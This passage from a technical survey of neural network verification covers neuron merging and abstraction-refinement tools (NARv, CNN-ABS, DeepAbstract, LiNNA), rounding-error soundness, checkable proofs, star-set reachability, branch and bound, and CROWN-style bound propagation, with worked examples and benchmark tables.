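In the example, v₁ lies in [0, 2] and v₂ in [0, 6], so their midpoints are 1 and 3, and NARv picks v₁. Freezing v₁ has a loss of 2 − 1 = 1. Merging changes the incoming weights of v₁ from (1, −1) to (4, −1), a relative change of 3/2, and those of v₂ from (4, −3) to (4, −1), a relative change of 2/7. Merging therefore has a loss of 3/2 × 1 + 2/7 × 3 ≈ 2.4, which is larger, so NARv freezes v₁. Like the 2020 rule, this rule does not use outgoing weights.

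When a counterexample is spurious, NARv scores each step by how much accuracy undoing it is likely to regain on that input, then undoes the steps with the highest scores. The score for a frozen neuron is the difference between its true value and the constant, and the score for a merged neuron is the difference between the merged value and the sum of the original values.

The score for merged neurons can be misleading, because the merged value replaces the value of each original neuron separately. At (1, 1), the merged neuron above has the value 5 and the originals add up to 4, so undoing the merge scores 1. Undoing the freeze of v₁ would also score 1, but the merge raises the output by 10 and the freeze raises it by only 2.

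NARv undoes steps until the counterexample disappears, and only then calls the solver again. It records which steps depend on others and undoes a step only if no remaining step depends on it. This solves the ordering problem from the 2020 scheme.

Liu and colleagues compared NARv with both versions of the 2020 tool on 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries for each perturbation size. All the tools used Marabou and had a one-hour limit. The table shows how many queries each tool solved.

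| Perturbation | NARv | 2020 tool, stopping early | 2020 tool, full merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888 | 892 | 884 |
| 0.02 | 881 | 815 | 731 |
| 0.03 | 893 | 497 | 368 |
| 0.04 | 886 | 327 | 233 |

At a perturbation size of 0.01, where all three methods solved nearly every problem, NARv took 50 seconds on average, compared with 629 and 1,373 seconds for the 2020 versions. Stopping the merging early did better than full merging at every perturbation size, contrary to the 2020 paper's finding.

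NARv also made the networks smaller. For the queries it solved, the last network had between 210 and 271 hidden neurons on average, fewer than the original 300. The 2020 tool's last networks had between 684 and 887. One reason for the difference is that NARv makes at most two copies of each neuron during preparation instead of four.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether NARv improves on solvers working alone. They used a network with 512 hidden neurons for MNIST and one with 600 for CIFAR-10, a data set of small colour photographs. Each query had a time limit of ten hours. Besides Marabou, they tried Planet, a complete verifier from 2017.

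| | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou | Planet alone | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: solved out of 100 | 69 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| CIFAR-10: solved out of 48 | 16 | 34 | 1 | 21 |

With Marabou, NARv reduced running time the most, by 86%, on MNIST queries with a perturbation of 0.03. On the easiest MNIST queries, it was slower than Marabou alone, taking 100 seconds instead of 60. With Planet, NARv reduced running time on MNIST by between 54% and 78%.

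The choice of solver could matter more than the abstraction. Planet on its own solved every MNIST query, while NARv with Marabou left five unsolved. Liu and colleagues justify using Marabou by calling it the most efficient of 13 tools in a 2021 competition. They acknowledge not testing NARv with verifiers that propagate sets of values through the network. Such verifiers already existed, and the residual-reasoning paper cites one, Beta-CROWN, among the leading tools.

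### Cutting a convolutional network

Networks for images often use convolutional layers, in which each neuron takes input from a small patch of the previous layer and all the neurons share the same weights. Many verifiers first convert these layers into ordinary ones, which can produce thousands of neurons. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz, 2022) simplifies such networks by cutting connections instead of merging neurons.

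The tool CNN-ABS picks a late convolutional or pooling layer, computes bounds for its neurons and deletes all their incoming edges. These neurons become extra inputs that can take any value within their bounds. The tool also removes earlier neurons that no longer lead to the output. The resulting network over-approximates the original because the real values of the cut neurons lie within the bounds.

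Suppose h = x and y = x − h, with x between −1 and 1. Then y is always 0. Cutting the edge into h lets h vary independently between −1 and 1, so y can be anything from −2 to 2. This is enough to prove y ≤ 5 but not y ≤ 1, because x = 1 and h = −1 give the spurious output y = 2. Refinement restores the edges into some of the cut neurons.

Cutting is closely related to freezing. If a cut neuron is inc, the output is largest when the neuron is at its upper bound, so freezing it at that bound gives the same maximum. Cutting does not require inc and dec labels, and it also works for properties that set a lower bound on the output.

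Ostrovsky and colleagues ran 900 robustness queries on three MNIST networks of between 2,719 and 4,636 neurons, with a limit of one hour. CNN-ABS solved 573, and Marabou alone solved 506. On the queries that both solved, CNN-ABS took 15.7% less time on average. In the same paper, Ostrovsky and colleagues also introduced better bounds for max-pooling layers, whose neurons output the largest of several values, and these bounds may account for some of the improvement.

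Gradual refinement contributed little. Of the 573 queries CNN-ABS solved, it solved 147 from the initial bounds alone, 358 on the fully cut network, 22 on a partly refined network, and 46 only after restoring the whole network. The order in which it restored neurons also hardly mattered. In a separate test on 100 queries, it solved 77 with the best of five rankings and 73 with a random order.

### Work since 2025

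Recent work uses merging for more than answering yes-or-no queries. A verifier may contain bugs, so some verifiers produce a proof that an independent program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* pairs such a proof for the merged network with the over-approximation proof described in an earlier section. Marabou's proofs grow with the number of case splits, so a smaller network should have a shorter proof. The paper presents a design and leaves its implementation and evaluation to future work.

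*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applies merging to provable explanations of a classification. Such an explanation is a set of input features whose values, if kept fixed, guarantee the classification even when the other features change within a given limit. A set that guarantees the classification on the merged network also guarantees it on the original, so one can search for explanations on the smaller network.

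No published work appears to compare any of these merging tools with today's leading verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, which a later section covers. The speed-ups above are all relative to Marabou, Planet or the 2020 tool, so they show that merging can help an older solver but not that it would help a current one.

Counterexample-guided refinement has also been used in α,β-CROWN without merging neurons. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) treats the verifier's case splitting as a CEGAR loop. It guides the splitting with a spurious counterexample, constructed directly from bounds that α,β-CROWN already computes, which avoids a computationally demanding exact solution. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this reduced the size of the search tree and the verification time compared with established splitting methods.

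## Merging neurons that behave alike on the inputs being checked

Most of the merging rules so far compare the neurons' weights, which can be a poor guide to behaviour. Suppose two neurons in a digit classifier differ only in their weights from one corner pixel. If that pixel is 0 in every image, the neurons always have the same value, however different those weights are. A merging rule can instead compare the values that neurons take on the inputs being checked.

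### Clustering on sample inputs

In *DeepAbstract*, Ashok, Hashemi, Křetínský and Mohr run the network on sample inputs, such as training images, and record each neuron's value on every sample. They then use k-means clustering to group neurons with similar values across the samples. In each cluster, they keep the neuron closest to the average, delete the others, and add the deleted neurons' outgoing weights to its own.

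Their small example has three hidden neurons and one output neuron, which computes

z₆ = ReLU(w₇z₃ + w₈z₄ + w₉z₅)

If z₄ and z₅ are almost equal on every sample, neuron 4 can represent both:

z₆ ≈ ReLU(w₇z₃ + (w₈ + w₉)z₄)

If w₈ = 2, w₉ = 3, and a sample gives z₄ = 0.2 and z₅ = 0.3, the two neurons contribute 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.3, and the merged neuron contributes 5 × 0.2 = 1.0. The error of 0.3 is the difference between the neurons' values, 0.1, times the deleted neuron's weight, 3. This error can be positive or negative, so the smaller network is not an over-approximation, unlike one produced by merging neurons with the same sign and direction.

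To choose the number of clusters, the method starts at the first hidden layer and uses binary search to find the fewest clusters that keep the network's accuracy from falling below a set limit. Ashok and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 1% on MNIST networks with six hidden layers. They could remove only 5.7% of the neurons when each layer had 50, but they removed 61.7% when each layer had 1,000, and accuracy in that larger network fell by 0.01%.

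The smaller network can be deployed in place of the original, and then only the smaller network needs a proof. For the network with 1,000 neurons per layer, the verifier DeepPoly had not finished after an hour on the original, but took less than 21 minutes on the smaller version. The clustering took another 214 seconds.

### Why agreement on samples proves nothing

If the original network stays in use, a proof about the smaller one is not enough. Consider a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

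y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(3x − 2)

Both neurons output 0 at the sample x = 0 and 1 at the sample x = 1, so clustering merges them into 2 · ReLU(x). At x = 2, however, the merged network outputs 4 and the original outputs 2 + 4 = 6. A verifier could prove that the merged network's output never exceeds 5 for inputs up to 2, even though the original's does.

Ashok and colleagues try to transfer results from the merged network to the original by bounding the error. They use DeepPoly to compute a lower and an upper bound for every neuron in the merged network. At each merged layer, they widen these bounds by ε, the distance between a deleted neuron's list of values and that of its representative, and pass the wider bounds to the next layer.

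In the worked example, the merged network gives one class a score between 5 and 13 and the other a score between 0 and 4, so the first class always wins. After widening, the first score is at least 5 − 2ε and the second is at most 4 + ε. The first class is still certain to win if 5 − 2ε > 4 + ε, that is, if ε < ⅓.

The method measures ε on the samples, but the proof uses it for every input in the region being checked. In the example with ReLU(3x − 2), the neurons agree on both samples, so ε is 0. For inputs within 0.1 of x = 1, the merged output is at most 2.2, and widening by 0 leaves this bound unchanged. But at x = 1.1 the original network outputs 1.1 + 1.3 = 2.4, so the method would "prove" the false property y ≤ 2.3.

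Their formula also fails when merged neurons have outgoing weights of opposite sign, because it multiplies ε by the sum of the weights. If two neurons have values 1.0 and 0.9 and weights 1 and −1, together they contribute 0.1 to the next layer. The summed weight is 0, so the formula gives a contribution of 0 with no allowance for error. Multiplying each deleted neuron's error by the absolute value of its weight would fix this.

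The table shows results on 200 images for a network with six hidden layers of 300 neurons. The first row gives the results of DeepPoly on the original network. In the other rows, the third column gives the number of images for which the widened bounds still separated the classes.

| Neurons removed | Time (min) | Images reported robust |
|---|---|---|
| none | 48 | 197 |
| 14.7% | 36 | 195 |
| 15.3% | 36 | 190 |
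| 18.1% | 35 | 63 |
| 19.4% | 34 | 0 |

DeepPoly proved 197 of the 200 images robust directly on the original network, so at least 192 of the 195 results in the second row are correct even if the method is flawed. The sharp drop in the last two rows comes from the widening. With 19.4% of the neurons removed, DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust on the merged network, but none of these results carried over to the original network. This may be partly because ε combines the differences on all samples into one Euclidean distance. If two neurons differ by 0.01 on each of 10,000 samples, ε is 1.

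### Replacing a neuron with a mixture of others

A neuron with no close match may still be predictable from several others. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (Chau, Křetínský and Mohr, 2023) therefore replaces a neuron with a weighted sum of neurons from the same layer. Its tool is called LiNNA.

In their example, neuron n₁ feeds two outputs with weights 1 and 2, n₂ feeds them with −1 and 3, and n₃ with −2 and 1. Suppose that n₁ = 0.5n₂ + n₃ on all samples (the coefficients are invented). Deleting n₁ then means adding half of each of its outgoing weights to the corresponding weight of n₂, and all of it to that of n₃. The new weights are −0.5 and 4 for n₂, and −1 and 3 for n₃. If n₂ = 2 and n₃ = 1, then n₁ = 2, and the network outputs −2 and 11 both before and after the deletion.

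LiNNA keeps the neurons whose values vary most across the samples and finds the coefficients by least squares. This took about a second on a network with three layers of 100 neurons. A greedy search for the best neurons to keep took 47 seconds and was more accurate on two of the three data sets. On MNIST networks of various sizes, the fast version of LiNNA took 2 to 3 seconds, while DeepAbstract took 187 to 2,420 seconds. The fast version also kept more accuracy than DeepAbstract at every level of reduction. For networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, Chau and colleagues could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy.

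They also bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. If the replacements are accurate to within ε on a set of inputs, then on those inputs the output error is at most

b(1 − aᴸ⁻¹)/(1 − a), with a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε

Here L is the number of layers, ‖W‖ measures the size of the weights, η measures how much the replacements change them, and λ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is 1 for ReLU. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by at most a and adds at most b. With a = 3 and b = 0.03, the bound is 0.39 for a network with four layers and about 33 for one with eight. Chau and colleagues concede that the bound is not very practical.

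Like DeepAbstract's bound, this one covers only inputs on which the replacements are known to be accurate to within ε. Chau and colleagues tested how well accuracy on the samples carries over to new images by removing 30% of a network's neurons and comparing the errors on test images with the largest errors on the training images. The test errors were usually much smaller, but for some neurons the error on a test image exceeded the training maximum, so that maximum was not a valid bound for all inputs.

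LiNNA can also refine a reduced network by restoring deleted neurons. It treats an image as a counterexample if the original and reduced networks classify it differently. Trying every deleted neuron and restoring the most helpful one took a median of one or two restorations to make the networks agree on an image, and 4 seconds on average. Restoring the neuron with the largest error took less than a second per image but required more restorations. On a network with five layers of 100 neurons, removing too many neurons and then restoring some by this faster rule preserved more accuracy than removing the right number at once. These experiments measure accuracy, and Chau and colleagues did not connect LiNNA to a verifier.

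### Merging by bounds

A sound version has to bound the neurons' values over the whole input set. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) first compute an interval for each neuron that contains its value for every allowed input. They then delete neurons whose intervals all lie within a tolerance δ of some common value, and turn the next layer's biases into intervals that account for everything the deleted neurons could have contributed.

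Take a network with one input x between 0.9 and 1.0, and two of its hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 0.05). Their values lie in [0.9, 1.0] and [0.95, 1.05]. Both intervals lie within 0.075 of 0.975, so a tolerance of 0.075 lets them merge. If their weights to a neuron in the next layer are 2 and −1, they contribute

2 × [0.9, 1.0] − [0.95, 1.05] = [1.8, 2.0] + [−1.05, −0.95] = [0.75, 1.05]

If that neuron's bias was 0.5, it becomes the interval [1.25, 1.55], and the two hidden neurons can be removed. This is sound because their true contribution always lies in the interval that replaces it. That interval is wider than necessary, as is usually the case with interval arithmetic. The true contribution is 2x − (x + 0.05) = x − 0.05, which only ranges from 0.85 to 0.95.

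The tolerance guarantees both that the two neurons are similar and that each interval is narrow, but only the narrowness limits the error in this calculation. If the second interval were [5.00, 5.10], the merged contribution would still be 0.3 wide. The method is therefore closer to freezing or cutting neurons than to the earlier kinds of merging.

If a ReLU is inactive for every allowed input, it contributes exactly 0, so deleting it doesn't change the network's outputs on those inputs. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) extends this to all stable neurons (those that are always active or always inactive) and produces a smaller network that computes the same outputs on the given inputs.

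Ladner and Althoff reduce the network while they verify it. Before processing a layer in detail, they compute its neurons' intervals with one quick step of interval arithmetic and delete some of the neurons. They then pass a zonotope (a kind of symmetric polytope), which is more precise than the intervals, through the remaining neurons. The user doesn't have to choose the tolerance δ. The tool first aims for a very small network and finds the matching δ by binary search. If the proof fails, it allows more neurons, until it reaches the original network. This refinement loop does not use counterexamples to guide it.

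The table shows how the tolerance affects two MNIST networks, one with logistic activations and one with ReLUs, each with six layers of 200 neurons. Each pixel could change by up to 0.005. "Still proved" is the share of images provable on the original network that were also provable on the reduced one.

| Tolerance δ | Logistic: removed | Logistic: still proved | ReLU: removed | ReLU: still proved |
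|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 76% | 69% | 45% | 76% |
| 0.01 | 63% | 99% | 45% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 58% | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 36% | 100% | 44% | 100% |

The tolerance hardly changes the size of the ReLU network because most of the deleted neurons are inactive for all allowed inputs. A large tolerance is still harmful because it deletes more neurons in early layers, which widens the intervals in later layers, so fewer neurons qualify for deletion there.

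On other MNIST networks, with two to six layers of 256 neurons, Ladner and Althoff removed 85% to 95% of the neurons and still verified all the images they tested. Convolutional networks also shrink well, since neighbouring pixels often have similar values. For three such networks trained on CIFAR-10, about 10% of the neurons remained. On a convolutional MNIST network, also compressing the input image left an average of 28 of the 784 input neurons and cut total time from 4.59 to 0.78 seconds.

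The ACAS Xu networks were harder to reduce. Ashok and colleagues had not tried them, partly because they suspected that such compact networks contain little redundancy. Ladner and Althoff removed 39% of the neurons for one property, and the time fell from 7.38 to 4.21 seconds. They also report that a later method with interval weights had shrunk ACAS Xu networks to ten neurons, but its output sets were up to 10¹⁷ in radius, too wide to prove anything.

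### One reduced network, one input set

The reduced network is valid only for the input set that produced the intervals. At x = 2, the two neurons in the example contribute 1.95, but the reduced network still allows only values from 0.75 to 1.05, so it cannot be used to prove anything about x = 2. Merging by sign and direction uses only the weights and works for all non-negative inputs, so it does not have this restriction.

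A reduced network remains valid on any subset of its input set because its intervals still contain every value, though they could be tighter. For x between 0.9 and 0.95, recomputing the contribution gives [0.8, 0.95], while the old interval is [0.75, 1.05]. In the ACAS Xu test, Ladner and Althoff reduced the network once and reused the reduced version while splitting the input set into smaller pieces.

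They also reused a reduced network in a simulated quadrotor controlled by a network that repeatedly takes the aircraft's state as input. Once the aircraft had nearly settled at its target altitude, they enlarged the set of possible states by a factor of 1.5 and reduced the network for that set. The analysis used the reduced network for 60% of the remaining control steps and returned to the original whenever a state fell outside the enlarged set.

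### Rounding errors and networks in use

Computers store real numbers with a limited number of digits, so, as with Reluplex, rounding errors can make an implementation of a sound method unsound. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. The result can also depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic that rounds down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

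A verifier can account for its own rounding errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The resulting interval contains the exact output of the mathematical network. But the deployed network also rounds, so its output may lie outside that interval. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the additions and behave differently depending on it. Every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the verifier would still analyse the mathematical network instead of the deployed one.

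Rounding can even break an assumption about the activation function. SoftSign, a smooth S-shaped function, never decreases in exact arithmetic, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) shows that a 32-bit implementation sometimes does. A method that assumes the function never decreases, and so evaluates it only at the ends of an interval, might then miss some values in between.

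### Proofs that another program can check

Checkable proofs guard against bugs and rounding errors inside the verifier. When a property holds, Marabou can record its search as a tree. Each branching point is a case split on one ReLU, and each leaf needs a proof that its linear constraints cannot all hold at once.

Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network whose output is y = f₂ + 2f₃, where f₂ and f₃ are ReLU outputs and so at least 0. The query asks whether y can be −1 or less. One can rewrite the equation as

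y − f₂ − 2f₃ = 0

If y is at most −1, the left side is at most −1 and cannot be 0. The proof for an end point is a list of multipliers that combine the constraints into such an impossible equation. By Farkas' lemma, such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other. Finding them may take a long search, but a program can check them in exact arithmetic using only multiplication and addition.

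These proofs get very large. Marabou also records each tighter bound it derives, many of which are unnecessary. Isac and colleagues trace which bounds each contradiction relies on and delete the rest. Their best method shrank the proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and cut checking time by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time.

A proof about a reduced network also needs a proof that the reduction is sound. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* uses both proofs with Ladner and Althoff's method. The soundness proof goes layer by layer. For each deleted group, the checker recomputes the interval that the group adds to the next layer's biases and confirms that all other weights are unchanged.

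Marabou does not support interval biases, so Elboher, Isac and colleagues propose two ways to encode them. One replaces each neuron's equation with two inequalities that use the lower and upper ends of the bias interval. The other adds an input variable that can take any value in the interval. To save time, their refinement loop first runs a verifier without recording a proof. The loop generates both parts of the proof only when the property holds on the reduced network. If either part fails, it refines the network and tries again.

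The paper's example contains an error that a checker must catch. Three deleted neurons contribute [−0.55, −0.45] to the output, and the remaining two contribute −5 × [0.18, 0.22] and [1.4, 2]. These add up to [−0.25, 0.65], but the paper gives the output range as [−0.05, 0.45]. It then uses this range as the bias in the Marabou query, although the merging rule requires [−0.55, −0.45]. The two parts of a proof could each be correct but describe different reduced networks, so a checker must also confirm that they describe the same one.

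Isac and colleagues measured Marabou's proofs without merging neurons, so the expected saving from smaller networks remains untested. A reduced network has wider intervals, so Marabou may need extra case splits to make up for the lost precision.

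## Reachable sets from convex relaxations, refined by case splitting

Convex relaxation methods over-approximate, layer by layer, the set of values a network can produce, without first merging or deleting neurons. If the final set is too large to prove the property, they refine it by splitting a difficult neuron into its active and inactive cases.

### The triangle around a ReLU

Let s be the weighted sum that enters a ReLU, and suppose s lies between l and u. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the neuron is stable and needs no approximation. Unstable neurons, where l < 0 < u, are the difficult ones.

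The graph of an unstable neuron consists of two line segments, one from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex region that contains both is the triangle with these three corners. Three inequalities describe this triangle relaxation, with z as the neuron's output:

- z ≥ 0
- z ≥ s
- z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The upper edge of the triangle runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). The relaxation is sound because the true output always lies in the triangle. The error is largest at s = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper edge has height −ul/(u − l). This maximum error is small when the interval barely crosses zero. With u = 1, it is about 0.09 for l = −0.1, compared with 0.5 for l = −1.

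In the running example, y = ReLU(b) + ReLU(a − b), the first neuron is always active. The second receives a − b, which lies in [−1, 1], so its upper edge is (a − b + 1)/2. The relaxed output is then at most

b + (a − b + 1)/2 = (a + b + 1)/2

which reaches 1.5 at a = b = 1. This is better than the interval bound of 2, but it still does not prove y ≤ 1.2. It equals the first bound that a MILP solver computes for M = 1, because letting the binary variable take fractional values produces the same upper edge.

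### Star sets

To carry such a relaxation through many layers, an analysis needs a way to store sets. A star set consists of a centre c, directions v₁, …, vₘ, and linear constraints on m coefficients. It contains every point

c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose coefficients α₁, …, αₘ satisfy the constraints. If the constraints keep the coefficients bounded, the star is a polytope.

A linear layer multiplies the star's centre and directions by the weight matrix, adds the bias to the centre, and leaves the constraints unchanged. Intersecting the star with a half-space adds one constraint and changes nothing else. *NNV* (2020), which describes a MATLAB tool of that name, notes that both operations are easier on stars than on ordinary descriptions of polyhedra.

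The inputs of the running example form a star with the centre (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and coefficients between 0 and 1, so α₁ is a and α₂ is b. The first layer computes the pair (b, a − b). It turns the directions into (0, 1) and (1, −1), so the new star contains the points

α₁(0, 1) + α₂(1, −1) = (α₂, α₁ − α₂)

The analysis then processes the ReLUs one at a time. It finds l and u for each neuron by solving two linear programs over the star. The first coordinate lies in [0, 1], so the ReLU leaves it unchanged, but the second lies in [−1, 1], so its neuron is unstable.

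An exact analysis splits the star in two:

- One piece gets the constraint α₁ ≥ α₂ and keeps its second coordinate. The output is α₂ + (α₁ − α₂) = α₁.
- The other piece gets the constraint α₁ ≤ α₂, and its second coordinate becomes 0. The output is α₂.

Both outputs are at most 1, so the analysis finds the true maximum and proves y ≤ 1, which implies y ≤ 1.2.

A relaxed analysis keeps a single star and introduces a new coefficient, α₃, for the neuron's output. The triangle gives the constraints α₃ ≥ 0, α₃ ≥ α₁ − α₂ and α₃ ≤ (α₁ − α₂ + 1)/2. The output is α₂ + α₃, with a maximum of 1.5 at α₁ = α₂ = 1 and α₃ = 0.5. The constraints still relate α₃ to the two inputs, and interval arithmetic loses this relation.

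Each exact step can double the number of stars, so it can grow exponentially. A relaxed step adds one variable and three constraints, which enlarges the linear programs for all later neurons.

Tran and colleagues applied stars to neural networks in 2019 and tested them on ACAS Xu. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), their exact analysis was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, and over 70 times faster than their earlier method based on polyhedra. The relaxed analysis was about 118 times faster than Reluplex but, unlike Reluplex, is incomplete.

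Later work extended stars beyond ordinary ReLU layers. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020) adapts them to images and convolutional layers, and *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) covers other piecewise linear activation functions.

### Choosing which neurons to treat exactly

The Genoa group behind NeVer adopted stars for its later tool, NeVer2. *pyNeVer* (Guidotti, Pulina and Tacchella, 2021) describes the tool's verification library, in which each neuron has its own level. The library relaxes an unstable neuron with the triangle at level 0 and splits it exactly at any higher level. Users can choose a fully relaxed analysis, a fully exact one, or any mixture of the two.

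The "mixed" analysis splits at most one neuron per layer, the one whose triangle has the largest area. For a neuron with the interval [l, u], that area is −lu/2. The area is 0.5 for [−1, 1] and 0.15 for [−0.1, 3], so the analysis would split the first neuron even though the second can take larger values.

Guidotti and colleagues tested the library on two ACAS Xu properties. Both require that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Each property applies to 42 networks, giving 84 queries. The comparison uses only the nine queries that the relaxed analysis left open, and the property holds in all nine.

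| Analysis | Unstable neurons split | Proved (of 9) | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed | none | 0 | 24 |
| Mixed | at most one per layer | 7 | 148 |
| Exact | all | 9 | 1,422 |

The mixed analysis proved most of the difficult queries in about a tenth of the time the exact analysis took. Marabou, the solver inside most of the merging tools, also proved all nine but took almost 17,000 seconds.

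The paper's formula for the triangle's upper edge has a wrong sign. As printed, it puts no upper limit on the new coefficient, so a relaxed star could be unbounded. The text describes the triangle correctly, and the tool is very unlikely to have produced these proofs with the printed formula.

Demarchi and Guidotti (2022), in *Counter-Example Guided Abstract Refinement for Verification of Neural Networks*, tried to choose the neurons with the help of a spurious counterexample. Their method works as follows:

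1. Run the relaxed analysis. If no point of the output star is forbidden, the property holds.
2. Otherwise, pick a random forbidden point of the output star.
3. Search for an input that produces this output. The search generates a cloud of random inputs, keeps the one whose output is closest, and repeats from there.
4. If the input is allowed and its output really is forbidden, the property is false.
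5. Otherwise, estimate how much each neuron contributes to the output on this input, and combine this "relevance" with the triangle areas to choose six neurons.
6. Split those six and run the analysis once more.

The published pseudocode omits the output check in step 4. It reports a violation whenever the input is allowed, even if the output only comes close to violating the property.

The search in step 3 may also be unnecessary, because a relaxed star still contains the coefficients of the original input. In the running example, the point with output 1.5 has α₁ = α₂ = 1, so one could run the network on a = b = 1 and see that it outputs 1.

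Demarchi and Guidotti tested two ways of combining relevance and area on the same nine queries. One picks the six neurons from the whole network, and the other picks one from each of the six hidden layers. They repeated each run ten times because the counterexamples are random, and the reported times are sums of the averages.

| Choice of neurons | Proved in every run (of 9) | Never proved | Successful runs | Total time (s) |
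|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest area, layer by layer (mixed) | 9 | 0 | – | 94 |
| Relevance × area, whole network | 4 | 2 | 58 of 90 | 111 |
| Relevance and area, one per layer | 4 | 3 | 55 of 90 | 93 |

The counterexamples made the results worse. The older mixed analysis now proved all nine queries, two more than in 2021, but the paper does not explain this improvement. Demarchi and Guidotti attribute the difference between the mixed analysis and the new methods to when each chooses the neurons to split. The mixed analysis measures the triangles in each layer after splitting neurons in the earlier layers, while the new methods choose all six neurons in advance, using triangles that the first splits will change.

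This is weak evidence against counterexample-guided refinement in general. The method finds its counterexamples by random search and refines only once, whereas a CEGAR loop would continue with a new counterexample. But the experiment shows that a simple measure of the approximation error can guide refinement better than a counterexample.

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2024) report in *NeVer2* that their tool was faster than NNV and slower in most cases than α,β-CROWN, the leading verifier, though it handled some tasks that neither of the others could. By then NeVer2 was also refining repeatedly. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) describes a version that grows a search tree, splitting unstable neurons in early layers first, or those with the largest approximation area, until it has an answer.

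### Branch and bound

Growing such a tree is known as branch and bound. It follows the same pattern as the CEGAR loop but splits the problem instead of restoring neurons:

1. Compute a bound on the output over the current set of inputs, using a relaxation.
2. If the bound proves the property for this set, discard the set.
3. If the network violates the property on some input in the set, stop: the property is false.
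4. Otherwise split the set in two and treat each part separately.

The property holds once no sets remain. Case splitting can use different levels of detail for different parts of the input set, whereas refining a merged network changes it for all inputs. An easy part may need no splits, while a difficult one may need thousands.

One way to split is by the sign of an unstable neuron's input. In the running example, the first upper bound on y is 1.5, which is too loose to prove y ≤ 1.2. Splitting on the sign of a − b lowers the bound to 1 in both parts, which completes the proof. Each part also has a smaller input set, which can narrow the intervals of other neurons and make some of them stable.

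The other way is to cut the input box. If one halves the range of b, the intervals for a − b become narrower and the triangles smaller:

| Range of b | Range of a − b | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | −0.75 to 0.5 | 1.15 |
| 0.75 to 1 | −1 to 0.25 | 1.2 |

After the first cut, only the upper half needs to be cut again. Two cuts therefore prove y ≤ 1.2, whereas one split on the neuron was enough for the same bound.

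Splitting input ranges works best when the network has few inputs. An image has thousands of pixels, so halving the range of one pixel usually changes little. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes PyRAT, a tool that splits input ranges on small problems and splits neurons on larger ReLU networks.

Splitting neurons also guarantees an answer eventually, because a network has finitely many ReLUs and fixing each one as active or inactive leaves a single linear program. Cutting the input box does not guarantee an answer, for reasons given in a later section.

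The difficulty of verifying a network can depend more on its number of unstable neurons than on its size. A program called Relusplitter demonstrates this by rewriting a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable neurons. The rewriting doesn't change whether a property holds, but it makes the property harder to verify.

### Bounds without linear programs

A search tree may have many thousands of parts, and solving linear programs for every neuron in each part takes too long. Linear bound propagation, the technique behind CROWN (2018) and its successors, uses substitution instead.

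To find an upper bound, the method starts with the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons. It replaces each unstable neuron with a straight line that lies above the ReLU if the neuron's weight is positive and below it if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons, and the method repeats the step until only the network's inputs remain. The resulting linear function is easy to maximise over a box, by setting each input to its largest value if its coefficient is positive and its smallest if the coefficient is negative.

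In the running example, the second neuron has a positive weight, so its upper edge takes its place:

y ≤ b + (a − b + 1)/2 = 0.5a + 0.5b + 0.5

Both coefficients are positive, so the bound is 1.5, reached at a = b = 1. This matches the bound from the star but doesn't require solving a linear program. Most of the computation is matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for many parts of the search tree at once.

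The lower line involves a choice. For any α between 0 and 1, the line αs stays on or below the ReLU, and different values of α give different bounds. Consider the network

m = a − ReLU(a − b)

which computes the smaller of a and b, and suppose that b is at most 0.5. The true maximum is then 0.5. Replacing the neuron with the lower line gives

m ≤ a − α(a − b) = (1 − α)a + αb

The bound is 1 when α = 0 and 0.5, the exact value, when α = 1. The successor α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

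Another successor, β-CROWN, handles the constraints that come from splitting neurons. In the part of the search where a ≤ b, the neuron in the last example outputs 0, so m = a. The input box alone then gives the bound 1, which is worse than the bound before the split. But b − a is not negative in this part, so adding any positive multiple of it can only raise the expression:

m ≤ a + β(b − a)

For β = 1 the right-hand side is b, and the bound is 0.5 again. The method optimises β along with α.

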